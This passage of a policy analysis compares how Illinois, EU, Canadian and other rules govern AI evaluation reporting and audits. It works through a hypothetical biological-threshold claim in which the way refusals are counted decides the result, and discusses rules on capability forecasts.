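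Illinois's ban on financial interests will shrink the pool of auditors further, depending on how the state interprets it. The ban applies to the auditing firm, while individual staff members' conflicts only have to appear in the report. The law permits payment for the audit, but it is less clear whether a firm has a financial interest in a company if it also earns fees for testing that company's models before release. A strict reading would exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, while a loose one would let them audit their own testing.

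### Official guidance on reporting

Official guidance specifies what a tester should disclose in more detail than the laws do. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by members of the international network of government institutes, recommends transparency by default so that others can replicate evaluations where feasible. Evaluators should state what a test is for, how it works, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the result is, and whether they have a conflict of interest. If the test uses an AI judge, they should also disclose the judge's version and prompt, and how far people checked its grades.

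The guidance lists three things to withhold: hazardous questions and answers, techniques for getting around safeguards, and enough of the test set to prevent contamination. For a secret test, the evaluator should instead explain how the questions were made and checked, possibly with invented examples. Governments and other trusted parties may see more than the public, as in the Frontier Model Forum's tiers.

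Because withholding a few questions does little against contamination, the Canadian department suggests giving a large share of a test only to impartial bodies such as the government institutes. An institute could then run the same hidden questions on many companies' models and mark the answers itself, although the public still couldn't rerun the test.

The Canadian guidance explains confidence intervals in a way that could mislead a second team repeating a test. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. The guidance describes this as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions, but the range is too narrow for that because the second score also varies by chance. If both tests have the same number of questions, the second score falls outside the first test's interval about one time in six,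 even when nothing has gone wrong.

The Canadian department also refers evaluators to NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks (NIST 800-2) and to a reporting template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. None of this is binding, but it could become so indirectly, because the three American laws require a company's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. A company that wrote "we report every biological test according to NIST 800-2" would face penalties for breaking that promise, but writing only that it "considers" the guidance would commit it to almost nothing.

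### One biological claim under each set of rules

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is below its biological threshold, which is a score of 60 per cent on 200 secret virology questions. The model answered 104 correctly (52 per cent) and refused 20, which the developer counted as wrong. If the developer had counted refusals as correct, as OpenAI does, the model would have scored 124 (62 per cent), which is above the threshold.

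| What needs checking | The public | The EU's AI Office | An Illinois auditor, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether 104 is the right count | No, unless the developer publishes the individual results | Yes, if it requests the results | Yes, if the results count as necessary for judging compliance |
| How the developer treated refusals | Only if the model report explains it | Yes, on request; five random samples have a 41 per cent chance of including a refusal | Yes, if the framework has a rule about refusals |
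| Whether a fresh run gives a consistent score | No, without the questions or the tested version | Yes, with the questions, harness and model | Only if the developer agrees to provide the model |
| Whether 60 is a sensible cut-off | Readers can criticise it if the developer publishes it with reasons | Yes, it can challenge the justification | Generally no, because the audit concerns compliance |

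Under the American laws, the public might only ever see a summary stating that the model was "below the threshold". California's regulator would have no express right to more for a released model. The AI Office could discover that the conclusion depended on the 20 refusals, but it might not be free to publish that finding, since model reports contain confidential information.

An auditor could also discover it, but if the framework didn't mention refusals, she would still have to report that the developer had complied. She could include the problem in her recommendations only by treating it as a weakness in the developer's controls. For this claim, a sentence in the public model report stating the number of refusals and how the developer counted them would be more useful than a year of audits, but none of the three American laws requires developers to include it.

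### Do any rules cover forecasts?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories that set risk tiers to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and other companies' forecasts. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

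The company puts the estimate in its safety framework, which goes to the AI Office. The public may get only a summary, which may omit the forecast. The code of practice also doesn't require companies to include the data and software behind the estimate, so even the AI Office might have to ask for them before it could reproduce the date. Without them, it could still compare each year's estimate with the last and ask why the date had changed.

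The American laws don't mention capability forecasts. But they define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable" risk, so a developer has to look ahead to some extent. They also require regular summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use. A company that expected its models to speed up its own research might say so in one of these summaries, which would be confidential.

The rules on frameworks may matter more, since a threshold decision can depend on a forecast, as Anthropic's did in November. If a company makes a forecast part of its framework, California can penalise it for not following the framework. When a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore see that a threshold has changed, but not whether a private forecast was the reason.

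The ban on misleading statements is poorly suited to checking forecasts because it exempts reasonable, honest statements even if they turn out to be wrong. To tell a reasonable forecast from a careless one, an investigator would need the version the company relied on at the time, with its data, assumptions and code. A company could overwrite that version the following month without breaking any express rule in the three state laws.
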